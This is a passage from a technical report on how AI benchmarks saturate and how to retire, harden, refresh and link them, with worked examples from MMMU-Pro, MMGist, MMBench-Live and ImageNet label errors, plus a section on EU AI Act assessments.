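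Using the full size can be too optimistic, because it leaves out differences between harnesses. OpenAI's and Vals AI's MMMU scores for the same models differ by two to three points. If such differences add an independent error of two points to each score in the example, the index is 0.35, which counts as moderate. The most realistic value is therefore between those in the two columns, and it depends on how carefully the testers controlled the harness.

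The choice matters for real benchmarks too. The table gives five that Akhtar and colleagues work through, with a last column that repeats the calculation at full size:

| Text benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Index, default | Index, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
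| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues found that changing the index's settings largely preserves the order of the 60 benchmarks in their study but changes most of their levels. Moving from the default to the full size gave a rank correlation of 0.92, yet only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their level. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth left just 48.3% at the same level. The index is therefore suitable for ranking benchmarks, or for following one benchmark over time with fixed settings. Under a rule such as "retire at 0.7", the decision to retire a benchmark would depend mostly on the choice of α.

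The index also can't be used to distinguish saturation from stagnation, because its ceiling is the best observed score. LiveBench has the highest index value in the table, although its leading models score only about 79%.

A tester who has each model's answer to every item can do better than either version. *PRISM-VLM* (Park and Kim, 2026) compares small vision-language models with a paired bootstrap. This method draws a new test of the same size at random from the existing items, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap between two models. After thousands of draws, the spread of the gaps gives the margin of error.

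Pairing helps because both models answer the same items, and the items they agree on don't contribute to the gap. In the 900-item example, the leader has about 30 more right answers than the fifth model. If the two disagree on only 60 items, and the leader is right on 45 of them, the standard error of the gap is about 0.85 points, compared with 1.5 points from the formula for independent samples.

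### What 60 text benchmarks show

Using the default settings, Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 in the very high range. They then looked for features that go with saturation:

| Feature | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 43% saturated among those up to two years old, 55% among those over five | The trend is not statistically significant |
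| Expert curation | Less saturation at similar ages | Age differs between the curation groups |
| Hidden test data | No clear difference | Only 4 of the 60 have hidden data |
| Open-ended answers | No clear difference | Groups of only 31 and 28 |
| Several languages | Less saturation | These benchmarks are 16 months younger on average |
| More items | Less saturation | The number of items is part of the index |

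In a joint analysis of all the features, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. The formula explains part of the effect of size, because it gives a larger test a lower index for the same pair of scores. Real gaps may also be easier to see on large tests, but this analysis can't separate the two explanations.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding test data doesn't prevent saturation on its own, but this conclusion rests on only four benchmarks with hidden data. One more or one fewer saturated benchmark would change the group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points, so the researchers could easily have missed a real benefit. Hidden data may also protect against contamination even if the best models still have similar scores.

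The finding on answer formats is more useful, because testers often remove the options from a multiple-choice test to make it harder. *DatBench* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, did this with AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, and the average score of 27 small vision-language models fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. The lower scores leave far more room for improvement, but the comparison by Akhtar and colleagues gives no reason to expect open-ended tests to last longer.

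Akhtar and colleagues excluded tests with images, so all 60 benchmarks are text-only. The formula works for any test scored by accuracy, but the "nearly half" figure is not an estimate for image benchmarks.

The study also depends on public leaderboards, many of which omit recent models. The gaps in the Video-MMMU results would distort a video index in the same way.

### MMGist, an audit of 18 image benchmarks

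*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, June 2026) looked for saturation in single items rather than whole benchmarks. Twelve models from five companies each answered 23,250 items eight times. The items came from 18 image benchmarks, including MMMU, MathVista, AI2D and ZeroBench. Average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items, so those items could do little to separate the models.

The researchers then applied three filters in turn:

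| Filter | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Five models average over 50% without the image (over 80% for yes-or-no questions) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Twelve models average over 90% with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Wrong key, ambiguous question or unreliable scoring | 1,569 | 7,262 |

For the last filter, simple rules flagged suspicious items, such as those every model got wrong. Five models then assessed the flagged items in two rounds, with each model given the others' verdicts before the second. Human experts reviewed every item that a majority of the models classified as faulty.

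The remaining 7,262 items, 31.2% of the original pool, make up MMGist. The share of items kept from each benchmark ranges from 96.0% for ZeroBench to 15.7% for MMMU. Five fairly small models averaged 51.2% on MMMU without the images, so the text-only filter accounts for much of MMMU's loss.

The two kinds of weakness overlap heavily. Of the roughly 11,600 items that were above 90% at the start, the text-only filter removed more than half, leaving 4,954. Models could often answer the removed items without the image. When an image benchmark saturates, testers should check the text-only baseline before concluding that models have learned to interpret its images.

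Yuan and colleagues compared 27 models on the original pool and on MMGist. The rank correlation was 0.98, the top three models stayed the same, and 21 models moved by one place or less. The average score was 20.3 points lower on MMGist. They also report a 78% increase in discrimination, measured as the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean (the coefficient of variation).

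Most of that increase comes from the lower mean. The standard deviation grew by about 20%, from 9.6 to 11.5 points. Removing easy items also stretches the scale without adding information. If two models score 90% and 88% on 1,000 items, and both get the same 500 easy items right, removing those items changes the scores to 80% and 76%. The gap doubles, but so does its margin of error, because the models still differ by 20 right answers. The practical gain is in compute. Running Qwen3.5-27B on all 18 benchmarks takes 775 GPU hours, and MMGist needs less than a third of the items.

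The results by skill are more informative than the average:

| Skill | Average of 27 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Visual logic | 22.5% | 40.4% |
| Medical images | 32.1% | 58.0% |
| Science and mathematics | 36.8% | 62.6% |
| Expert knowledge | 40.3% | 70.2% |
| Visual perception | 52.4% | 75.4% |
| Diagrams and text in images | 56.4% | 82.3% |
| Spatial understanding | 60.4% | 79.7% |

Filtering lowered the average score for expert knowledge from 72.9% to 40.3%, but the average for visual logic fell only from 31.1% to 22.5%. Exam-style questions had therefore lost much more of their value than visual puzzles had. Visual logic is partly hard by design, since some of that group comes from ZeroBench.

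Moving five models from low to high reasoning effort raised their average score in science and mathematics from 38.9% to 49.1%, but in visual perception only from 59.2% to 60.7%. A single score across all skills would hide which ones still leave room for better vision.

### The problem of filtering with current models

MMGist's filters depend on the models that Yuan and colleagues used. Filtering with any group of models leaves the items that those models find hard, so their scores on the remaining items will be low whatever the reason for the difficulty. The researchers take the 20-point drop as a sign that weak items had inflated the original scores. But some of the drop would have appeared even if every removed item had been a fair test of vision, because the second filter removes items for being easy.

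Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that later models may also saturate the filtered set, and they suggest repeating the filtering with newer models. As with B-Clean, each repeat produces a different test, so its scores can't simply extend the old series. The strongest models in Yuan and colleagues' comparison include Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, both of which now have successors.

Filtering could also favour some models over others. An item that one of the filtering models answers from text alone is more likely to be removed, and that model then loses an easy point. Of the five models used for the text-only filter, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell four places in the ranking and GPT-5-Mini fell two, but two others rose and one kept its place, so there is no clear sign of bias. A tester can check more directly by repeating the filter without a given model and seeing whether that model's rank changes.

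The stable ranking is only modest evidence that the filter chose good items. The DatologyAI team points out that a random selection can also preserve a ranking when the models range from very weak to very strong, and in its experiments random subsets quickly reached a high rank correlation. The team therefore prefers to measure how well each item tracks overall ability, using the correlation between answering it correctly and a model's total score. By this measure, the best 40% of items in its document tests retained about 90% of the ability to tell models apart, while a random 40% retained less than half.

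An item that every model gets wrong has no correlation with ability, so this selection method would discard it, even though future models could show progress on it. *DatBench* therefore reserves up to 20% of each subset for items that none of its 27 models solved and that GPT-5.2 judged to be correct and clear. All 27 models have 10 billion parameters or fewer, so frontier models may already solve many of these items.

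### Wrong answer keys among the hardest items

An item that every model fails is valuable if it is hard but useless if its answer key is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the corrected labels from ReImageNet to measure how many of the original labels on ImageNet's 50,000 test images are wrong. The share is 11.1% overall, 28% among the images that one standard classifier gets wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels get wrong.

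Guo explains the rise with a short formula:

$$\theta=\frac{\pi\,c}{f}$$

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f is the share of all images that every model fails, and c is the share of wrongly labelled images that every model fails. The result, θ, is the share of wrong labels among the images that every model fails. For the 66 classifiers, π is 11.1%, f is 3.8% and θ is 61%, which makes c about 21%. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives 1.7%. A wrongly labelled image is therefore about 12 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to be failed by every model.

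Some of the other failures aren't hard images either, because they show several labelled objects and the model may have named a different one. In only 11% of the failures with a clear verdict does the image show a single object with a correct label, and no model named a class present in the image. Someone building a harder test would look for these images.

Questions about images show a similar pattern. On VQA v2, Guo called an official answer disputed if fewer than half of the ten annotators had given it. Answers were disputed for 19% of a sample of 50,000 questions, but for 66% of those that six vision-language models all failed. Disagreement among annotators doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, so the figure is not directly comparable to the one for ImageNet. In the MMGist audit, all 12 models failed 695 items, and people found faults in 27.8% of those items.

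Automatic judges can overstate how many questions are faulty. The DatologyAI team used GPT-5.2's verdicts to discard 24.3% of MMMU-Pro as wrong, ambiguous or too low in resolution, but accepted that its strict policy might remove some valid items. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.0% on MMMU-Pro in the Mirage study, which would be difficult if almost a quarter of the questions had no usable answer. Judges can also miss errors, as Guo's two model judges did when they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator found in ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because a classifier had misclassified them.

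Human review seems to prevent many of the label errors that come from selecting images a model gets wrong. For ImageNet-A, people looked through such images and picked out clear ones of single objects. The annotator found wrong labels on 10% of a sample, about the same rate as in ImageNet. In ImageNet-Hard, also built from model failures, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

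Wrong answer keys distort the estimate of the remaining room for improvement more than the ranking of models. When Guo accepted only correct labels for ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet images, the best model's score rose by just one point, because it also lost credit for matching wrong labels. The top ten models moved by at most two places. Wrong keys also lower the highest achievable score, so a leading model with a high score may have much less room to improve than it appears to have, as on OSWorld, which includes impossible tasks.

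Correcting the answer keys can also show that a test still has something to measure. Guo selected ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified and tested 36 other models on them. Their accuracy was 22% on all the selected images and 44% on the 444 whose single label both available relabellings confirmed. The models therefore still got more than half of the images with confirmed labels wrong.

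### A retirement checklist

A benchmark is used up as a measure of progress when it cannot distinguish a perfect model from the current leader. This happens when the gap between the leader's score and the highest achievable score is smaller than the smallest difference the benchmark can reliably detect.

For zero-shot classification on ImageNet, the estimated ceiling is 87.9%, and CoCa scored 86.3% in 2022. The remaining 1.6 points are fewer than the 3.9 points by which SigLIP 2's score moved when only the class names and sentence templates were changed, so the original labels are used up for comparing the best models. On MMMU, Gemini 3.1 Pro is still about 11 points below the rough ceiling of 99%, and a difference of two to three points would be detectable if the harness stayed the same. MMMU can therefore still measure improvement, but many of its questions can be answered from the text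 alone, which is a good reason to stop using the full set as a test of vision.

Before retiring a benchmark, a tester should:

1. Run the current leading models with one harness, including any that the public leaderboard lacks.
2. Have people check the items that every model fails, along with a random sample of the rest, and estimate the ceiling from both.
3. Compare the top models item by item with a paired bootstrap, and add the error from reasonable changes to the harness.
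4. Repeat the test without the images and compare the models again on the items that need them.
5. Look at each skill separately, because one may still separate models after the average has stopped doing so.

The results then point to one of these decisions:

| Top models | Position of the best score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different with the images | Below the ceiling | Keep the benchmark |
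| Different only because of text-answerable items | Anywhere | Remove those items or stop using it to measure vision |
| Too close to separate | Far below the ceiling | Keep it and test each new kind of model |
| Too close to separate | Ceiling unknown | Check the answer keys before deciding |
| Too close to separate overall, but not on one skill | Near the ceiling overall | Keep the items for that skill |
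| Too close to separate on every skill | Near the ceiling | Retire it as a measure of progress; keep it, if valid, as a minimum requirement |

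## Replacing a benchmark without losing the trend

When a tester retires a benchmark, the series of scores stops, often just as people want to know whether progress has slowed. The replacement has to distinguish between current models, and the tester has to work out how the new scores relate to the old ones.

### Four ways to renew a test

A tester can make the old questions harder, as Yue, Zheng and colleagues did in *MMMU-Pro* (2024), or keep the same kinds of question but replace the items on a schedule, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues did in *MMBench-Live* (2026). A tester can also keep the items private, as Google DeepMind does with its project-file test, or write longer and more realistic tasks, such as those in OSWorld 2.0.

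| Choice | Cost | Expected life | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden old questions | Expert review of every question, once | About two years for MMMU-Pro | Newer models find new shortcuts in the same material |
| Refresh on a schedule | About $30 per update for MMBench-Live | Long for weaker models, short at the frontier | The new questions are no harder than the old ones |
| Keep tasks private | Expert writing, plus about $220 to $6,400 to run one leading model on Google DeepMind's test | Until models master the tasks | Outsiders can't check the answers or the grading |
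| Write longer tasks | Expert writing, plus up to thousands of dollars per model | Unclear; the best reported strict score on OSWorld 2.0 doubled within five months | Too few tasks to detect small gains |

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formula that helps to compare these choices. They write an item's power to separate models, d, as:

$$d=\phi(\theta-c)\,(1-z)$$

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. The item's exposure, z, runs from 0 to 1 and covers both leaks and training aimed at the test. The function φ peaks when difficulty matches capability.

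Making a benchmark's items harder raises θ but barely lowers z, because the source material stays public. Refreshing the items lowers z but leaves θ unchanged. Keeping the test private keeps z low, but c still rises, so the test still saturates. To stay useful for frontier models, a test needs items that are both hard and unexposed.

### Hardening: MMMU-Pro

To build MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues first removed the MMMU questions that models could answer from the text alone. Four language models answered each question ten times without the image. The researchers dropped a question if at least three of the four models got it right more than five times. They then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 from each of 30 subjects.

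Experts then raised the number of options from four to ten, with GPT-4o proposing new ones and Claude 3.5 filtering them. They also rejected 70 questions with a weak connection to the image, which left 1,730. Finally, annotators took photographs and screenshots of each question on a display, varying the fonts and backgrounds. In this version, the model receives the question, options and figure as one picture, with no separate text. The official score is the average of the scores on the ten-option version and the picture version.

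| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLaVA-OneVision-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMMU | 69.1 | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| Text-answerable questions removed | 64.7 | 63.7 | 52.3 |
| Ten options | 54.0 | 55.0 | 38.0 |
| Question inside the picture | 49.7 | 48.0 | 24.0 |
| Official MMMU-Pro score | 51.9 | 51.5 | 31.0 |

Across all the models tested, the official score was 16.8 to 26.9 points below the MMMU score. GPT-4o lost the most, 10.7 points, when the number of options rose. If it had known some answers and guessed the rest at random, it would have lost only about 5.7 points, so it had probably also been ruling out weak options. LLaVA-OneVision lost another 14 points when the text moved into the picture, so the two formats test partly different skills.

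Scores then rose quickly. The table below gives scores for the official format, without tools. Developers reported the later scores, which are taken from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and LLM Reference's *MMMU Pro*, a collection of published results.

| Model | Date | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | at launch, September 2024 | 51.9% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 76.4% |
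| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 84.1% |

Within seven months, o3 scored higher on MMMU-Pro than GPT-4o had on the original MMMU. The best developer score in the table then rose by less than eight points over the next year and a half. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists higher scores for the newest models, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both at 89%, but part of that rise may come from the change of tester.

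Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* lists the benchmark as saturated and archived, with a last update on 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.6%, and the next 13 models were within about three points of it. But Vals AI used only four answer options, which undid the change that had lowered GPT-4o's score the most. Making the benchmark harder therefore extended its useful life by about two years in the easier format and perhaps slightly longer in the official one. The text filter also became less effective, since GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% on MMMU-Pro in the Mirage study without seeing the images.

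The two formats also explain some differences between published scores. Vals AI reports 88.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Google reports 80.5%. The number of options is a more likely cause of such gaps than Vals AI's prompt, because GPT-4o's four-option score was already 12.8 points above its official score at launch. LLM Reference attributes the gaps to the prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning.

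### Refreshing: MMBench-Live

MMBench-Live replaces the questions in MMBench, a general multiple-choice image test, and keeps the same 20 skills. AI models do nearly all the work:

1. A model describes each skill and the visual patterns common in its questions. Many of MMBench's spatial questions use maps, for example.
2. The system searches selected websites, recent Flickr uploads and images posted in the past year. A judging model inspects the first ten results of each search, and if fewer than seven fit the skill, another model rewrites the query.
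3. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash write candidate questions, each with an answer and a plan for checking it.
4. Software tools carry out the plan, for instance by locating objects or reading text. A language model that can't see the image works out an answer from the tools' output. The system keeps the question only if this answer matches the original one.

One update produced about 5,900 questions in one to two hours for about $30, or half a cent per question. Liu and colleagues estimate that people would need one to two months to make a test of this size, at a cost of thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. In hand checks of random samples, 96.06% of the answers were correct, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 96%. In one faulty question, about toy cars in a tilted grid, the tools located the cars correctly but the checking model misclassified a row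 as a diagonal.

The evidence on rank stability is thin. Liu and colleagues compared six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the old and new versions and found a rank correlation of 0.83. With only six models, the correlation would be this high even if every model swapped places with a neighbour in the ranking. Across individual skills, the correlation was 0.43.

The ranking also depended on which AI models built the test. In a second version, Qwen models took over describing the tasks and searching for images. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from third place to first, gaining 2 points while the other five models each lost 2 to 3. The choice of images may have favoured a model similar to the one choosing them, but the older Qwen2.5-VL lost 3 points, so being a Qwen model doesn't alone explain the result.

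To test for contamination, Liu and colleagues measured how much a model's confidence falls when they reword a question. A model that has memorised the original wording should be less confident on the new one. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence fell by an average of 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on MMBench-Live.

That model came out before GPT-5 Mini, so it can't have memorised questions that GPT-5 Mini helped to write. The 0.0060 therefore probably has another cause, such as rewording that makes some questions less clear, and only the excess on MMBench suggests memorisation. The check covers only text, so it can't show whether a model has seen the images.

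### Does a refresh help near the ceiling?

Replacing a benchmark's questions with equally difficult ones does little to measure progress among models that have nearly solved the old test. Liu and colleagues didn't test any frontier models, but LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, already scores 74.8% on MMBench-Live, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 83.1%. If a frontier model scores 94%, it can gain only about two more points before reaching the ceiling, however often the questions change.

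The refresh can still help check whether contamination inflated the old score, provided that an older model's results show the new questions are no harder. If a model scores 94% on both versions, its high score is less likely to be due to contamination.

Automated writing also limits how hard the new questions can be. *LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to write questions about figures and tables in recent scientific papers, then dropped about 30% of them because a text-only model repeatedly answered them correctly. Claude Sonnet reviewed the rest. In a preliminary hand check, this review cut the share of wrong answers by 38.5% and removed 6.15% of the valid questions. Shabtay and colleagues chose not to add more reviewers because requiring more models to agree would remove hard questions along with faulty ones.

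Frequent updates without human review therefore work best for questions that current models can already answer and check. Testers who want new questions at the frontier of model ability can let the system collect fresh images, but they will probably need experts to write the questions.

### Private tests and who pays for them

A private test protects questions that are expensive to replace. According to Artificial Analysis, the leading models cost between $1.11 and $31.97 per task on Google DeepMind's 200 private tasks, or about $220 to $6,400 for a full run. These figures exclude the cost of having experts write the tasks and grading criteria.

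Keeping a test secret also requires trust. Google DeepMind wrote the tasks and enters its own models, while Artificial Analysis has exclusive use of the test. Using an independent tester reduces this conflict of interest, but outsiders still can't check whether the tasks favor one developer's models. Testing a closed model also means sending its developer the questions, so the tester needs the developer to agree not to keep the questions or train on them.

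Esposito and Zhang argue that such tests will become more expensive because, as models improve, fewer people can write questions that test them. They assume this rising cost in their model and support the assumption with pay data for more than a thousand professionals on one platform, micro1. The $30 update to MMBench-Live does not contradict their argument, because its questions are well below the frontier.

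Esposito and Zhang also expect private companies to spend too little on test quality. Suppose another round of expert checks costs $50,000 and is worth a total of $200,000 to the people who rely on the scores. If the producer can collect only a fifth of that value, it earns $40,000 and has no commercial reason to pay for the checks. They therefore recommend public or quasi-public funding for item pools that stay secret and change over time. The procedures for writing and grading the items would be public, and an independent body would oversee them, so outsiders could examine how the test works without seeing its questions.

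### Linking the old test to the new one

Joining raw scores from two tests can reverse the apparent trend. GPT-5 scored 84.2% on MMMU in August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on MMMU-Pro in July 2026. A chart that switched from MMMU to MMMU-Pro would show a decline, although the newer model beats GPT-5 by 4.6 points on MMMU-Pro.

To link the two series, a tester should:

1. Choose several old and new models, from weak to frontier, before retiring the old test. Some should be downloadable, so that they will still be available years later.
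2. Run all of them on both tests with the same harness, and save every answer.
3. Keep a block of old questions, called anchors, unchanged in the new test.
4. Convert the scores to log-odds and estimate how one test's scores map onto the other's.
5. Check the estimate on models left out of the calculation.
6. Publish both raw series, the conversion and its error, and mark the break on the chart.

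The second step needs care because a failed run can distort the link. Vals AI reports that Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8% on four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, but that the smaller Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.9%. The most likely cause is a fault in the run or in the code that reads the answers.

OpenAI published scores on both MMMU and MMMU-Pro for eight models, enough for a worked example. Four of them show the pattern:

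| Model | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | Log-odds, MMMU | Log-odds, MMMU-Pro | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 55.4% | 33.0% | 0.22 | −0.71 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.8% | 60.3% | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| o3 | 82.9% | 76.4% | 1.58 | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 84.2% | 78.4% | 1.67 | 1.29 | 0.38 |

The simplest link adds the average offset, 0.57 for the eight models, to every MMMU-Pro result. It fits badly here because the offset shrinks as models improve. A straight line fitted by least squares does better:

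$$\text{log-odds on MMMU-Pro}=1.38\times\text{log-odds on MMMU}-1.02$$

This line comes within 1.5 points of all eight MMMU-Pro scores. A stricter check is to predict results from the launch paper, which were not used in the fit. The line predicts 52.2% for GPT-4o (measured 51.9%) and 50.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (measured 51.5%). It is less accurate for LLaVA-OneVision-72B, which did poorly on text inside pictures, predicting 34.4% (measured 31.0%). The line therefore works best for models similar to those used to fit it.

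The slope of 1.38 means the same improvement looks 38% larger in log-odds on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU. Correcting both tests for guessing leaves the slope at about 1.4. Shifting the MMMU-Pro series by a fixed amount would therefore make progress look faster just because the test changed.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% on MMMU-Pro is a log-odds of 1.59. Adding 1.02 and dividing by 1.38 converts this to 1.89 on MMMU, or 86.9%. OpenAI's models therefore gained 0.22 in log-odds in the 11 months after GPT-5, or 0.24 a year, compared with 0.70 a year between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Using the average offset instead would have given a later rate of 0.52 a year, more than twice as high. The 0.24 estimate is provisional because GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any model used to link the two benchmarks, and OpenAI ran it with more reasoning effort than GPT-5.

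Anchor questions help keep the link up to date, since every later model answers them as part of the new test. The set of anchors has to be fairly large, because even with 200 of them, a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points. Anchors can also leak into training data. If new models improve much more on the anchors than on the other questions, the tester should suspect contamination and exclude the affected anchors from the link.

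When a benchmark replaces all its questions, linking the old and new scores depends on models that took both versions. For LiveXiv, Shabtay and colleagues test every new model on each update but rerun only a few old ones. They use an item response model to estimate how the other old models would have scored on the new questions, which reduces the number of evaluations by roughly 75% or more. Their item response model assumes that questions differ only in difficulty, so it is less suitable when the format also changes.

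Sometimes a new version of a benchmark changes only the grading. Terminal-Bench 4.1, for example, uses the same 66 computer tasks as version 4.0 with updated checkers, according to Artificial Analysis. A tester that saved the outputs and the final state of the machine from old runs can regrade them without running the models again.

An unmarked change of benchmark can mislead even careful readers. Stanford HAI's annual survey lists Vals AI's results under MMMU, but scores such as 81.5% for GPT-5 and 88.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro match those on Vals AI's MMMU-Pro page, so they almost certainly come from the four-option version of MMMU-Pro. The MMMU series that starts with GPT-4V's 56.8% and ends with 88.2% therefore changes tests partway through.

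The correction is small. At launch, GPT-4o's log-odds were 0.20 lower on the four-option version than on MMMU. Adding 0.20 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's log-odds gives about 90% on the original MMMU and raises the rate for the whole series from 0.77 to about 0.86 a year. The rate calculated from Vals AI's scores alone does not change. GPT-5's scores from OpenAI and Vals AI differ by 0.19 in log-odds, and the change of test could explain nearly all of that gap, which looks like an effect of the harness.

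### Keeping everyday tasks in view

One objection to ever harder tests is that they drift away from what users need. Most people want a model to do things like read a menu or find the date on a form, and a test made of questions that the best models get wrong contains few such tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) already noted in *LMMs-Eval* that open models often beat GPT-4V on benchmarks but gave users a worse experience.

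A buyer who relies on a single score from a hard test can also choose the wrong model. On Google DeepMind's project-file test, Claude Fable 5.2 leads overall but comes first, alone or tied, in only five of ten industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads in healthcare, and Claude Opus 5.5 in construction.

Testers can answer much of this objection by keeping a regression set that costs little to run, a broad collection of ordinary tasks that every new model should still pass. Google DeepMind divides its grading into "Regression" criteria, which cover the basics, and harder "Climb" criteria, which separate strong models. Only the Climb criteria count towards the headline score. Testers should report both, because otherwise a model could get worse at the basics without any change in its published result.

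Newer models are sometimes worse than older ones at ordinary tasks. On MMBench-Live, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80.4%, below the 83.1% of the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gap was larger on questions that compare details of several objects (70.7% against 77.5%). Liu and colleagues saw a similar reversal on the original MMBench.

A regression set can be small. Zhang and colleagues shortened benchmarks by grouping similar questions and keeping representative examples. On four benchmarks, six LLaVA models' scores on the reduced sets correlated with their full scores at 0.87 to 0.99. They intended the sets for tracking a model during development, which is similar to a regression check, rather than for ranking different model families.

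Comparing answers item by item makes even a small loss visible. On a 1,000-question set, 30 newly wrong answers and 10 newly right ones lower the score by 2 points, with a standard error of about 0.6. Easy questions help here, so an inexpensive refresh like MMBench-Live's can keep the set free of memorised items long after the set has stopped distinguishing the best models.

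## How fixed regulatory assessments go out of date

Replacing a benchmark doesn't update decisions made with the old one. A fixed assessment is an approval, classification or risk judgement that someone makes once, from tests run on one date, and then relies on. It can be correct when it is made and wrong two years later, even if the product hasn't changed.

### Four ways an assessment fails

| What changes | Image-based example | Why the old result misleads |
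|---|---|---|
| The approved model | The supplier of an invoice reader lowers the image resolution to save money | The tests describe a version that customers no longer use |
| The tools around the model | A model approved for describing screenshots gets software that lets it click and type | The tests measured the model without those tools |
| The test's power to separate models | Nearly every leading model passes the image exam that a buyer relies on | A pass no longer helps the buyer choose |
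| What other models can do | Strangers can work out where a published photograph was taken | The assessor assumed that nobody could |

A small change to an approved model can make it much worse for one use without affecting another. In Yang and colleagues' encoder comparison, using the lower of two image resolutions reduced the score on scanned documents by a third but did not reduce the score on general questions about photographs. A supplier who made a similar change to an invoice reader could still pass a spot check on photographs, even though the model had become much worse at reading invoices.

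Better tools can improve performance more than a new model does. OpenAI's o3 completed more than twice as many OSWorld-Verified tasks inside an agent framework as it did on its own. An assessor who tested only the bare model would have correctly reported that it failed most computer tasks, but that finding would have been wrong for a product someone could build with it.

When a test stops discriminating, a pass mark loses its meaning. A buyer who requires 85% on Vals AI's version of MMMU-Pro accepts all 14 of the leading models, however much they differ at the buyer's own task. Esposito and Zhang describe this loss with a formula for the score s that a model of true quality q receives:

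$$s=q+\xi+\frac{\varepsilon}{B}$$

Here ξ is a systematic bias, for example from contamination, ε is random error, and B is the benchmark's validity, which falls as models become too capable for its questions. Suppose a model is truly 5 points over a safety limit and the random part of its score has a standard deviation of 2 points. It will then score below the limit and wrongly pass 0.6% of the time. If B halves, the standard deviation doubles to 4 points and the chance of a wrong pass rises to about 11%. These figures don't include the effect of any bias.

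Real scores on a saturated test bunch together instead of scattering, so the formula is better read as describing how little can be inferred about ability from a score. Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, because regulators often can't revise them as fast as the benchmarks go out of date. They consider saturation most harmful when the benchmark was a poor measure to begin with, because the high scores then make an open question look settled.

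An assessment can also go out of date when the product, its tools and its test all stay the same. For example, a photo archive that removed location data from its pictures in 2021 may have judged them safe to publish, but whether they are still safe depends on what other people's models can extract from them today.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, relies heavily on assessment before sale. A system can count as high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside check under the product laws listed in Annex I, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The Annex III uses include remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, which often work from images.

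The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended law, under which a modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance for a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial.

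This definition covers an unplanned change of model. It also covers new tools if the provider builds them into the system and they affect compliance. But it doesn't apply when a benchmark saturates or when a rival's model makes an old assumption false, because the system hasn't changed. Separate duties to monitor products after sale may reveal such problems.

In 2026 the EU postponed most of these obligations. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, sets these dates:

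| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Ban on AI systems for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

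The postponement for Annex III is 16 months. If the frontier on Epoch AI's general index keeps rising at its recent pace of 14 points a year, it will gain about 19 points in that time, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Technical standards drafted now therefore have to cover models that don't exist yet.

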